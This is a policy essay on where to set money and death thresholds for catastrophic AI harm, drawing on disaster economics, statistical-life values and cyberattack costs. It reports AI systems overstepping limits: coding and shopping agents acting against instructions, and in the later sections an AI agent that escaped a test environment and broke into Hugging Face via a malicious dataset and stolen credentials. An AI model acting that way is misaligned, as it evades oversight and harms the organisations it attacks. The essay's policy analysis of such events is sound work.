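Natural disasters provide evidence about how much output countries lose after a catastrophe, and for how long. *Unmitigated disasters?* (von Peter, von Dahlen and Saxena, 2012), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), used records from the reinsurer Munich Re to study 2,476 major catastrophes in 203 countries and territories between 1960 and 2011. A catastrophe counted as major if it killed at least 100 people or caused at least $250 million in losses. The median one reduced growth by 0.6% to 1.0% at first and led to a cumulative output loss two to three times as large, or roughly 1.2% to 3%.

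A threshold of 1% or 2% for cumulative output would therefore include many ordinary disasters in a disaster database. It might include even more than these figures suggest, because von Peter and colleagues conclude that catastrophes permanently affect output. If GDP stayed 2% below its expected path, the yearly shortfalls would total 10% of a year's GDP after five years.

They trace most of the lasting damage to losses that insurance did not cover. Their main example is two magnitude 7.0 earthquakes in 2010, each close to a major city. The one in New Zealand caused $6.5 billion of direct losses, or 5.3% of GDP, but killed nobody. Insurers covered 81% of the losses, and the economy kept growing. The one in Haiti killed 220,000 people and caused $8 billion of direct losses, or 126% of GDP. Insurance covered less than 1% of the losses, and economic growth fell from 3.5% to −5.1%.

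This comparison is a serious objection to a 5% mark for destroyed assets, because New Zealand's 2010 earthquake would have exceeded it. A second earthquake struck the same region in February 2011. The OECD estimates the losses from both years' earthquakes at about 20% of GDP, yet growth remained positive. Foreign reinsurers paid about $3.5 billion of the 2010 losses, which left New Zealand with a net loss of $3 billion, or about 2.4% of GDP.

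A mark of 5% of one year's output would correctly count Haiti's disaster as a national catastrophe and exclude New Zealand's. If Haiti's economy would otherwise have grown by 3.5% again, its GDP in 2010 was about 8.3% below the expected level (1 − 0.949 ÷ 1.035). New Zealand had no comparable fall in output. Haiti's case also counts against a 10% mark, which would exclude one of the deadliest disasters ever to strike a developing country.

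Economists disagree about how long such losses last. Von Peter and colleagues cite studies that variously found positive, negative and no significant effects on growth. One of them, by Hochrainer, found that GDP was on average 2% to 4% lower five years after disasters whose direct losses exceeded 1% of GDP. If that gap widened evenly, the output lost over the five years would total 6% to 12% of a year's GDP. On that evidence, a disaster with direct losses of little more than 1% of GDP could exceed a 5% mark that counts output lost over five years.

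Countries recover more from larger crises. Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues estimate in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* that consumption falls by about 30% in the average disaster and reaches its lowest point after six years, but that countries later regain roughly half of the loss. When Barro and Ursúa filtered out short-lived declines from their data, the number of GDP disasters dropped from 152 to 70.

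Insurance might help less after an AI catastrophe than it did in New Zealand. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that unprepared insurers would rush to exclude AI from their policies, and that businesses without cover might then stop using AI. It puts the cost of the September 2001 attacks at $150 billion, of which $56 billion was for lost lives and property, so most of the cost came from disrupted business.

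Financial markets may also have a breakpoint. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Impacts of Severe Natural Catastrophes on Financial Markets* (2020) reports that significant damage to markets tends to accompany total losses above $1 trillion. That is 3.1% of this year's American GDP, fairly close to 5%. But the report is based partly on the Centre's own invented scenarios, and it considers losses to the world economy, where $1 trillion is only 0.8% of a year's output.

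### What a government can pay for

The argument for using a share of GDP was that a catastrophe exceeds the state's power to respond, so the percentage should have something to do with what a government can pay. No single figure fits all governments. A simple formula shows why:

Largest affordable loss = F ÷ (t + g)

Here F is the money a government can raise through reserves, new borrowing and foreign aid, as a share of GDP. For each dollar of lost output, the government loses t in tax revenue and spends g on relief and repairs. The table applies the formula to two invented governments, both with a g of 50 cents.

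| | Government with good credit | Government with poor credit |
|---|---|---|
| Money it can raise (F) | 10% of GDP | 2.5% of GDP |
| Lost revenue per dollar of lost output (t) | $0.40 | $0.12 |
| Relief and repairs per dollar of lost output (g) | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Largest affordable loss | 11% of GDP | 4% of GDP |

The first government could absorb a loss more than twice as large as 5% of GDP, but a 5% loss would be too much for the second. The result depends mostly on F. If lenders panicked and the first government could raise only 4% of GDP, its limit would fall to 4.4%. A threshold set as a percentage of GDP can't account for this, since lenders' confidence may change within days.

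The government's bill also grows when a disaster destroys property. In the Austrian model, the once-in-1,500-years flood immediately raised the ratio of government debt to GDP by 10 percentage points, partly because GDP fell. Poledna and colleagues assumed that the government would compensate households for only about a third of their housing losses. After a brief recovery, the ratio rose by almost another 10 points in the downturn after the rebuilding boom.

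The *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2013*, from the UN's disaster-reduction office (UNISDR), uses a more direct measure of strain. It compares national revenue with the "fiscal losses" from a once-in-250-years earthquake, meaning damage to assets for which the government is responsible, including public buildings and the homes of low-income communities. A similar comparison would work well as a second test for AI catastrophes if it also included emergency spending and lost taxes. Otherwise, an attack that damaged none of these assets would seem to cost the government nothing.

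Foreign aid complicates any fiscal test. Haiti received $2.9 billion in aid in 2010, the year of its earthquake, compared with an average of $0.35 billion a year over the previous two decades. The increase was equal to about 40% of its GDP. The aid did not make the earthquake less of a catastrophe, so a rule that tests whether a country could cope alone should leave emergency aid out of F.

### The cost to people's welfare

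Losing $1,000 hurts a poor household more than a rich one. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, in which a person's welfare is the natural logarithm of their consumption. Under this assumption, halving a person's consumption reduces their welfare by the same amount whether they are rich or poor.

Suppose that everyone in a country consumes the same amount and that total consumption falls by 5%. If the loss falls evenly on everyone, the average change in welfare is:

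ln(0.95) = −0.0513

If a tenth of the people bear the whole loss, each of them loses half of their consumption, because 5% of the total is half of the 10% they had. The average change is then:

0.1 × ln(0.5) + 0.9 × ln(1) = −0.0693

The concentrated loss is 35% worse than an even loss of the same total size. An even fall in consumption would have to be 6.7% to do as much harm, since 1 − e^(−0.0693) = 0.067.

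That difference may seem surprisingly small for an event that halves the living standards of millions of people. Logarithmic utility is a rather mild assumption about how much people dislike large losses. Economists describe that dislike with a number called relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. Barro and Ursúa needed a value of about 3.5 to explain the returns that investors have demanded on shares. With that value, the concentrated loss is as bad as an even fall of 14.2%:

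(1 − x)^(−2.5) = 0.1 × 0.5^(−2.5) + 0.9, which gives x = 0.142

Who bears the loss can matter more than whether the threshold is 5% or 10% of GDP. If a 5% loss fell entirely on a twentieth of the population, and those people consumed the average amount, they would have nothing left, and the harm would be infinite under logarithmic utility. The poorest people consume less than average, so a smaller loss would leave them with nothing.

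A 5% loss spread evenly across the population is much harder to call a catastrophe. GDP per head grew by about 2% a year on average in Barro and Ursúa's long record. At that rate, losing 5% returns people to the living standards of about two and a half years earlier. Many would be angry, but few would say their country had suffered a disaster.

The calculation can't justify 5% in particular, because welfare falls almost in proportion to the loss. An evenly shared loss of 4% lowers welfare by 0.041, and one of 6% lowers it by 0.062. The calculation also assumes that lost GDP reduces consumption by the same percentage, but in a short crisis people can often draw on savings or borrow. A government that compensates the victims can spread a concentrated loss across everyone, which is another reason to care about its finances.

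### Spending 5% of GDP on AI risk

Jones argues that it could be worth spending 5% of GDP every year to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. His figure is for spending on reducing risk, so it doesn't support a 5% threshold for damage.

Jones's basic calculation starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers are willing to spend to save one life. On this basis, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that is at least 5% of GDP a year. Jones adds that the right amount depends on how effective the spending would be. In his fuller model, most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even if future generations are given no weight.

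The basic calculation measures the value of preventing deaths and leaves out the economic damage from the catastrophe. Changing its assumptions changes the answer, even if the economy is no more or less fragile. If the risk of death were 0.5% instead of 1%, the same arithmetic would give 2.5% of GDP a year. If the 1% risk were spread over ten years instead of 20, it would give 10%.

A country can also bear a cost of 5% of GDP more easily when it has chosen to spend the money. A government that spends this much on safety can plan for it, raise taxes gradually and stop if the spending doesn't work. People have no time to prepare for a blackout that destroys the same amount of output, and the cost falls on whoever happens to lose electricity. Jones's comparison with the pandemic suggests that people will accept a loss of about 4% of GDP when they think it will save enough lives.

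### One year's output, five years' output or assets

The threshold has to be higher if it counts output lost over five years instead of one. If a country recovers as quickly as in the earlier power outage example, its five-year loss is 1.85 times its first-year loss, so a 5% loss in the first year adds up to about 9% of one year's GDP. If the country never recovered, the total would be 25%.

The table compares the four percentages on each measure, always as a share of one year's GDP before the event.

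| Mark | Output lost in one year | Output lost over five years | Assets destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Common in any economy | Less than the median major natural catastrophe | EM-DAT's level for a "significant" disaster |
| 2% | Happens about one year in four in rich countries | Within the range for the median major natural catastrophe | Far below the turning points in the Austrian model |
| 5% | Rare in rich countries; includes Haiti in 2010 | Equal to a first-year loss of 2.7% with the recovery in the outage example | Includes New Zealand's 2010 earthquake |
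| 10% | Excludes Haiti in 2010 | Slightly more than a first-year loss of 5% with the same recovery | Near the middle of the turning points in the Austrian model |

The 5% threshold works best for output lost in one year, measured against what the country would otherwise have produced and without counting rebuilding as a gain. A loss that large stands out from ordinary recessions in a rich country, and a government with poor credit would struggle to pay for it.

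The evidence doesn't favor 5% over 4% or 6%. Australia's 4% is about as defensible, and it would be easy to find cases that support 6%. Marks of 1% and 2% are harder to defend for a national catastrophe, although they may be useful for triggering an investigation. A mark of 10% would leave little doubt that an event was a national catastrophe, but the United States would have to lose $3.18 trillion in a year to reach it.

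For output lost over five years, the mark should be about 10% of one year's GDP. This would include slower harms that the one-year test misses. Suppose a series of attacks on the $500 billion economy kept output 3% below its expected path for four years. The loss would not reach 5% in any single year, but it would total $60 billion, or 12% of a year's GDP. A 5% mark over five years would also include an American loss of $1.59 trillion, which averages only 1% of GDP a year.

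For destroyed assets, about 15% of GDP is a reasonable mark, though the evidence is weaker because it depends on one model and an assumed ratio of capital to GDP. A rule could treat a loss as a national catastrophe if it exceeded any of the three marks. The hypothetical power outage, with a loss of 5.4% of GDP, would exceed the first mark.

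## Checking the loss figure against deaths

Most definitions of critical harm can be met by either a financial loss or a number of deaths. SB 53, for example, sets these thresholds at $1 billion and 50 deaths or serious injuries. Since either threshold triggers the same duties, the two should represent similarly serious harms. Dividing the money by the deaths gives an implied price per death, which rule-makers can compare with the price governments use elsewhere.

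### The value of a statistical life

Officials deciding whether to pay for a crash barrier have to weigh its cost against the deaths it may prevent. The sum they use for each death avoided is called the value of a statistical life. It comes from what many people will give up for a small reduction in their own risk, and it isn't the price of any particular person's life.

Suppose that 10,000 workers each accept $1,420 less in yearly pay for a job in which the risk of being killed is lower by 1 in 10,000. On average, one fewer of them dies each year, and together they have given up $14.2 million:

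Value of a statistical life = $1,420 ÷ (1 ÷ 10,000) = $14.2 million

Economists usually estimate the value by comparing wages in safer and more dangerous jobs, after allowing for differences in skill, or by asking people in surveys what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. Both methods have weaknesses. Wage comparisons can mislead because workers may not know the risks they run, and people with few choices may take dangerous jobs for little extra money.

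The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The 2012 figure came from a review of published studies, according to the department's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, and analysts have since raised it in line with prices and real incomes.

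Other agencies' values for a life are open to dispute. American product-safety regulators proposed to value a child's life at twice an adult's, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites critics, including the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who saw "no sound rationale" for it.

### Dollars per death in each definition

The table shows the implied price per death for several definitions and compares it with $14.2 million. All the prices are simple divisions.

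| Definition | Money | Deaths | Dollars per death | Multiple of $14.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 billion | 50, including serious injuries | $20 million | 1.4 |
| xAI, August 2025 | $1 billion | 100 | $10 million | 0.7 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | $200 billion to $900 billion | 2,000 to 9,000, including grave injuries | $22 million to $450 million | 1.6 to 32 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | $1 billion | 50 | $20 million | 1.4 |
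| MIT expert study, top level | $100 billion | 1 million | $100,000 | 0.007 |

SB 53's loss and death thresholds match reasonably well, since the $20 million per death they imply is close to the official value. New York and Illinois use the same numbers. The match won't last, because the $1 billion is fixed while the official value has grown by about 3.5% a year since 2012. At that rate, the official value would pass $20 million around 2035.

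The wording of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows a wide range of values per death, but taking both of its numbers at their lowest natural reading, or both at their highest, gives $100 million, about seven times the official value. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, uses the same two numbers as SB 53. The company's two frameworks therefore imply different values per death, and the higher may be about five times the lower. The higher value may not last, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was revising the *Preparedness Framework* in August.

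The outlier is the MIT study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which asked 272 experts how likely various levels of harm were. Its value of $100,000 per death is 1/142 of the official $14.2 million. At the official value, a million deaths would correspond to a loss of $14.2 trillion, and a loss of $100 billion would correspond to about 7,000 deaths.

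### Which test an event meets first

When the thresholds for deaths and economic loss don't match, the one that is easier to meet decides most cases. An event meets the loss threshold first if it costs more per death than the definition's implied price (the loss threshold divided by the deaths threshold), and the deaths threshold first if it costs less. If the implied price is very low, almost every event that qualifies does so through economic loss.

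The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people and cost about $150 billion, or roughly $50 million per death. That is above the MIT scale's dollar figure per death, so the attacks would count as catastrophic on that scale because of their cost, although the deaths were only 0.3% of the million required. OpenAI's figure is higher, at $100 million per death. The attacks would count as severe harm under its definition because of the deaths, since the cost falls short of the $200 billion threshold.

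Haiti's 2010 earthquake caused $8 billion of direct losses and 220,000 deaths, or about $36,000 of losses per death. It would easily meet OpenAI's deaths test but neither of the MIT tests. A scale that classes the 2001 attacks as catastrophic but not the Haitian earthquake is flawed.

In the MIT study, Saeri and colleagues report that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, assuming no new efforts to reduce the risks. The average for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%. A loss of $100 billion was enough for an outcome to count as catastrophic, even without a million deaths, because the experts were told to choose the highest level that any type of harm reached.

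Saeri and colleagues concede that the thresholds at each level might not be equivalent, that some experts may have concentrated on financial harm because it is easier to quantify, and that small changes in the thresholds could move a risk across the 10% line. The levels below the top one also equate human and financial harm inconsistently. According to MIT FutureTech, "substantial" harm means 1 to 99 casualties or $1 million to $100 million of loss, which is about $1 million per casualty at either end. "Severe" harm extends to a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. A loss of $50 billion fits none of the levels, because "severe" stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion.

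Even a well-matched pair of tests leaves a gap, because "or" doesn't add harms together. An AI-directed attack that killed 49 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither test in SB 53. Valuing the deaths at $14.2 million each brings the total harm to about $1.6 billion. Drafters could close the gap by adding the two fractions:

Deaths ÷ 50 + loss ÷ $1 billion

The attack scores 0.98 + 0.90 = 1.88, and any score above 1 would count. The price is a slightly more complicated rule.

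### A severity scale built from deaths

Other researchers have started from deaths and then worked out the economic loss. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors estimate the likelihood of each chain of events that could end in harm, and rate its severity on a scale of six levels.

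Wisakanto and colleagues set the number of deaths for each level with a formula based on the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Starting at 21, the sequence runs 21, 34, 55, 89, 144. Multiplying these numbers cumulatively gives 21, 714, 39,270, about 3.5 million and about 503 million. Rounded, each product is the upper limit of one of the first five levels and the lower limit of the level above it. They chose a formula that grows this fast because harm from AI can cascade through society, and they picked the starting point to give practical levels. The formula keeps the levels well apart, but it isn't evidence about how large AI disasters are likely to be.

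They then translated the deaths into equivalent amounts of other harms, including money. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | $10 million |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million |
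| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | $800,000 |

Four of the six levels set the economic loss at $10 million per death, reasonably close to the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. The $40 billion at level 4 is only $1 million per death and may be an error for $400 billion. The job losses at that level, 12 million people out of work for a year or more, are 300 per death, the same as at levels 1 and 2, so only the dollar figure is inconsistent.

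The slip, if it is one, would change some results. For example, a $100 billion loss with a 5% chance of occurring is at level 4 if the limit is $40 billion, and the overall risk score is 7 on a scale from 0 to 9. If the limit is $400 billion, the loss is at level 3 and the score is 6.

Level 6 probably has a different explanation. Valued at $10 million each, 500 million deaths would equal $5,000 trillion, about 40 years of world output at this year's level. No economy could lose that much, so at the top of a scale the loss figure can't rise in proportion to deaths.

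Despite these irregularities, the scale is useful for checking other definitions. SB 53's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion both fall at level 2, as they should if the two harms are similarly severe.

### 5% of American GDP in deaths

The same arithmetic can test the 5% benchmark for a national catastrophe. In the United States, 5% of projected 2026 GDP is $1.59 trillion. At $14.2 million per death, that is equivalent to about 112,000 deaths, or 3.3 per 10,000 people in a population of roughly 340 million. The $14.2 million figure is for 2025, but updating it to 2026 would lower the total by only a few thousand deaths.

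The Australian guidelines set the economic threshold for a catastrophe at 4% of GDP and the matching threshold for deaths at 1 in 10,000 people. In the United States, the deaths threshold would be 34,000, worth about $483 billion or 1.5% of GDP. The two thresholds therefore don't match at the American value per death either. A loss of 4% of American GDP is $1.27 trillion, or about $37 million for each of the 34,000 deaths.

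Lowering the economic threshold to 1.5% of GDP would remove the mismatch, but ordinary recessions would then count as catastrophes. Raising the deaths threshold to 3 in 10,000 would also remove it, but an attack that killed 90,000 Americans would then fall short. Neither change seems an improvement. A factor of three is small on a scale whose levels are ten times apart, and there is a decent reason for the deaths threshold to be stricter, since a country can recover lost output but not lives. A rule could sensibly keep 5% of GDP for economic loss and 1 in 10,000 for deaths.

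The conversion becomes unreliable for much larger numbers of deaths. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks of death, and people who would pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death couldn't pay 1,000 times as much to avoid a 1 in 10 chance. If 1% of Americans died, the conversion would put the harm at about $48 trillion, one and a half times the country's GDP.

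### The same calculation in a poor country

In a hypothetical country of 20 million people with a GDP of $20 billion, or $1,000 per person, a 5% loss is $1 billion. The number of deaths equivalent to that loss depends almost entirely on whether the value assigned to a life varies with income.

Economists describe this with an income elasticity, the percentage by which the value rises when income rises by 1%. To carry a value from one country to another, they use:

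Value in country B = value in country A × (income in B ÷ income in A)^elasticity

American GDP per person is about $93,500, which gives these results:

| Elasticity | Value of a statistical life | Deaths equal to 5% of GDP | Deaths per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same value everywhere) | $14.2 million | 70 | 0.04 |
| 1 (value proportional to income) | $152,000 | 6,600 | 3.3 |
| 1.5 (value falls faster than income) | $15,700 | 64,000 | 32 |

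With an elasticity of 1, the number of deaths per 10,000 people equivalent to the loss is the same in every country, because the loss and the value of a life are both proportional to income. The U.S. Department of Transportation recommends an elasticity of 1 for projecting the American value of a life as incomes change, but that doesn't show that it holds between countries whose incomes differ 90-fold.

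The second row values a life in the poor country at about 1% of an American one. Many people will find this offensive, and as a measure of what lives are worth, it is. But it reflects what people can afford to pay for safety more accurately than the first row, which values one life at 14,200 times the average income. The first row also makes 70 deaths in a country of 20 million equivalent to a national catastrophe, whereas the Australian level for a country that size would be 2,000.

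The right value to place on a life depends on the kind of threshold. A share of GDP compares a country's loss with the size of its own economy, so a value proportional to income fits it. A dollar threshold that adds up losses across the world should use the same value for everyone. Otherwise a developer could owe less care to people in poor countries, which a rule on critical harm should not allow.

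### Injuries, indirect deaths and the refusal to compare

The figure of $20 million per death for SB 53 assumes that all 50 victims die, but the law counts serious injuries equally. If a serious injury is a tenth as bad as a death, 50 injuries are equivalent to five deaths, and the figure rises to $200 million. With 25 deaths and 25 injuries, it is about $36 million. The casualty test is therefore easier to meet than the simple division suggests. A drafter who wants it to match the loss test should count each injury as a fraction of a death or set a separate threshold for injuries.

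Economic losses can also cause deaths. Families who lose their income may skip medicines, and a government short of revenue may close clinics. If every $100 million of lost output led to one death, a figure invented for illustration, a $1.59 trillion loss would cause 15,900 deaths and add about 14% to the harm. The effect should be stronger in poor countries, where people have less to fall back on. These deaths are a reason to set the economic loss threshold somewhat lower than the value of a statistical life implies, but it is hard to say by how much.

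A more basic objection is that lives and money can't be exchanged at all, so no amount of ruined property is as bad as 50 deaths and dividing dollars by deaths is a mistake. People who hold this view should object to the definitions themselves, because any rule that attaches the same duties to 50 deaths and to $1 billion implies a rate of $20 million per death, whether or not its drafters calculated it. If they refuse to look at the rate, they may end up with one like the MIT scale's, which is worse for people who think lives matter more than money.

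Legislators can require the same report for two harms without believing that they are equally bad, just as a city can charge the same fine for littering and illegal parking. This defence works for disclosure rules, where exceeding the threshold has few consequences. It is much weaker for a rule that decides whether a company may release a model, because such a rule trades one harm against the other in practice. Drafters who want to avoid the comparison can give deaths and money separate limits with separate duties, which the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues favoured.

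## Setting the lower limit for loss caused by AI

Critical harm should begin at a loss of about $1 billion. The lower limit has to exclude losses that insurers, courts and ordinary regulators can handle, while including events that warn of something worse. A monetary limit excludes manageable losses fairly well but is bad at catching warning events, because the most worrying AI incidents of 2026 seem to have cost very little. The duty to report incidents therefore shouldn't depend on the same figure.

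### Losses too large for ordinary remedies

Two recent disruptions show roughly how large a loss can get before ordinary remedies stop working. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, grounding planes and closing businesses. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly, and that cyber insurance would cover at most 10% to 20% of that because policies had low limits and companies had agreed to bear large losses themselves.

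Another estimate, from the analytics firm CyberCube, is that insurers would pay between $400 million and $1.5 billion, CIO Dive reports. Even a loss of that size could be the worst single loss in more than 20 years of cyber insurance, so insurers have little experience paying much more than $1 billion for one event.

The second case is the cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in August 2025. Hallam (2025), in *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*, reports that factories stayed shut for over a month, at a cost of around $2.5 billion. The British government then guaranteed most of a £1.5 billion loan to the company, according to teiss. A loss of less than 0.1% of GDP was enough for the government of a rich country to intervene.

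Companies can sometimes absorb uninsured losses. Airlines lost an average of $143 million each in the CrowdStrike outage, according to Parametrix, and most could absorb it. Courts can also make a careless company pay for damage, but only up to what it owns. A developer with yearly revenue of $500 million could probably settle a $50 million claim but would go bankrupt over a $5 billion one. All this suggests a limit in the low billions of dollars, but doesn't settle whether it should be $1 billion or $3 billion.

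### The American precedent from 2011

The US government chose a similar sum for cyberattacks. The Department of Homeland Security's *Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011) lists events that could test the whole country's preparedness and sets a minimum size for many of them.

| Event | Smallest harm that counts |
|---|---|
| Earthquake, flood, hurricane or wildfire | $100 million of direct economic loss |
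| Cyberattack with physical effects on infrastructure | $100 million of loss, or one death |
| Cyberattack on data | $1 billion of loss |
| Accidental food contamination | 100 people in hospital and a response by several states |
| Armed assault | One death or injury |

The Department of Homeland Security says only that expert judgement and available data informed these thresholds. It doesn't explain why an attack on data must cost ten times as much as an attack on a dam to qualify. One plausible reason is that physical effects put lives at risk. Officials also declined to treat the money and casualty thresholds as equivalent. They set no minimum for some events, because the psychological effect could make an event nationally important even with few deaths and little financial loss.

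A chapter of a later working draft, *Cyber Event affecting Data* (2015), shows that the $1 billion figure had little basis. In the summer of 2011, intelligence experts estimated how often attacks of that size would occur, and the government classified their estimates. The project team couldn't obtain a defensible estimate of what such an attack would cost. To help the experts imagine one, the team gave them a list of examples that included the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share values fell by about $1 trillion within minutes before recovering.

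The category covers only attacks that people cause intentionally, and it leaves out espionage, accidents and equipment failures. It would exclude the CrowdStrike outage and, on a literal reading, a break-in that an AI agent carried out without being told to. The $1 billion figure is a useful precedent for the scale of loss that worries a national government, but its definition predates the kind of event that AI rules address.

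### Apollo Research's use of the figure

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, borrowed the $1 billion figure for a report on loss of control, meaning events in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. In that report, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) adjust the figure for inflation to about $1.4 billion and call anything smaller a "deviation", which causes some harm but is easy to contain. They divide anything larger into "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain at great cost, and "strict" loss of control, which nobody can reverse, as in human extinction.

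They picked the highest economic threshold in the 2011 assessment. For an AI system that damaged a power grid, the assessment's own threshold would be $100 million, or about $140 million after the same adjustment.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to see what other researchers mean by loss of control, and found 40 relevant scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic loss. The table gives ten of those estimates.

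| Scenario | Estimated loss | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system hacks into financial systems and steals money | $3 billion | The scenario refers to "billions of dollars" |
| An email assistant gradually makes Americans more anxious | $6.32 billion a year | Medical costs for 2.74 million more people with anxiety disorders |
| AI systems cause blackouts in the US and EU | $2.26 trillion | 5% to 15% of electricity demand unmet for three months |
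| A security system locks staff out of hospitals, banks and ports | $13.3 trillion | Damage from Hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled up to the whole US |
| Terrorists release biological weapons with an AI system's help | $14.4 trillion | Average of two estimates for COVID-19 |
| People shut down an automated economy they no longer control | $16.7 trillion | A 15% fall in world GDP, as in the Great Depression |
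| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | Average of the world's total wealth and a sum that values each life at $50,000 |

Some of these estimates are very rough. The hurricane comparison ranges from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion, and the $50,000 per life is less than 1% of the value the American government uses. The report gives the low end of the blackout estimate as $0.82 billion, but 82 million megawatt-hours at $10,000 each is $0.82 trillion.

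Stix and colleagues observe that every concrete scenario lies above $1.4 billion, and infer that "loss of control" doesn't refer to smaller events. That seems fair as a point about how researchers use the phrase, but it is weak evidence for where critical harm begins, because people who write scenarios choose dramatic ones. The estimates would also fit other thresholds. A limit of $100 million would include every scenario in the table, as $1.4 billion does, and limits of $10 billion and $1 trillion would both exclude only the theft and the email assistant.

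Stix and colleagues' discussion of deviations is more useful to a rule-maker. They mention a coding agent that deleted a company's database despite instructions to change nothing, and a shopping agent that bought something without asking. Both caused losses far below $1.4 billion. But they accept that some contained events could be "canaries in the coal mine" for larger ones, and the loss from a deleted database would fall below any plausible threshold.

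### Seven candidates tested on real events

The most costly cyber events of the past decade and the AI intrusions of 2026 are a better test than scenarios. The NotPetya malware spread from a Ukrainian software firm in June 2017 and paralysed companies around the world. The usual estimate of the damage is $10 billion and comes from the White House, but the official statement of February 2018, quoted by The Cipher Brief, described the damage only as "billions of dollars". Six of the largest victims reported losses totalling about $2.3 billion, including $870 million at the drug company Merck.

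The full cost may be higher, because the victims' customers lost money too. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that the disruption's spread through supply chains amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. The study's first version estimated customers' losses at $15 billion (Roland, 2020, *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*), but it has since been revised.

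The best estimate of the Jaguar Land Rover cyber incident's cost to the UK is £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates the severity of cyber events, as reported in Wells (2025). The incident disrupted more than 5,000 organisations.

In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) describes how the agent used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's machines, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's log of the attack recorded more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had reached customers' data or altered public models, though it was still investigating. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California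 to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI later admitted one of its models had escaped a test environment and carried out the attack, and that Anthropic said its Claude models had got into three outside organisations.

Nobody appears to have published a loss estimate for any of these intrusions. To give a rough sense of scale with hypothetical figures, if 200 people at $1,500 a day each spent 30 days investigating and rebuilding systems, the work would cost $9 million. The true cost could be several times larger and still be far below $500 million.

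The next table shows which events exceed each candidate limit. Losses include lost output as well as damaged property. AI didn't cause the first three events, but the table compares them with the limits as if it had. The GDP shares use British GDP (roughly £3 trillion) for Jaguar Land Rover and American GDP for the rest.

| Limit | NotPetya, 2017 (about $10 billion) | CrowdStrike, 2024 (at least $5.4 billion) | Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 (about $2.5 billion) | AI intrusions, 2026 (no estimate) |
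|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| $1 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| $10 billion | Borderline | Not on the Fortune 500 figure | No | No |
| $100 billion | No | No | No | No |
| 0.1% of GDP | No | No | No | No |
| 1% of GDP | No | No | No | No |
| 5% of GDP | No | No | No | No |

A limit of $100 billion or more would have excluded every cyberattack so far, including NotPetya, which the White House called the most destructive and costly in history. A limit of 0.1% of GDP would have excluded them too, except perhaps NotPetya in Ukraine, where the attack began and the economy is much smaller. These limits are sensible for a larger disaster, but a developer who planned only for losses of that size would be preparing for an event without precedent.

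Whether an event exceeds a limit of $10 billion can depend on which losses are counted. NotPetya exceeds it if customers' losses are included, but may fall just short otherwise. The limit also seems too high for a lower limit because it would exclude the cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover, after which the government had to support the company's borrowing.

These events don't show whether the limit should be $500 million or $1 billion. If NotPetya had hit only Merck, the $870 million loss would have exceeded the lower figure but not the higher one, though that difference seems minor. The definition of loss matters far more. Most of the damage at Jaguar Land Rover and in the CrowdStrike outage was lost business, so a law that counts only property damage might exclude both events at either figure.

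### The case for a lower limit

Small attacks are worth learning about because they tend to come before large ones, but that is a weak reason to count them as critical harm. A limit of $5 million might have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, but it would also cover a vast number of ordinary frauds and ransomware attacks in which a chatbot wrote an email. The intrusion was alarming because of what the system did, and a rule can describe that behavior directly.

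Small countries are a stronger reason, since the island state in the earlier examples could lose half its economy and the loss would still be under $1 billion. Setting the threshold at the lower of a fixed sum and a share of GDP solves most of this problem.

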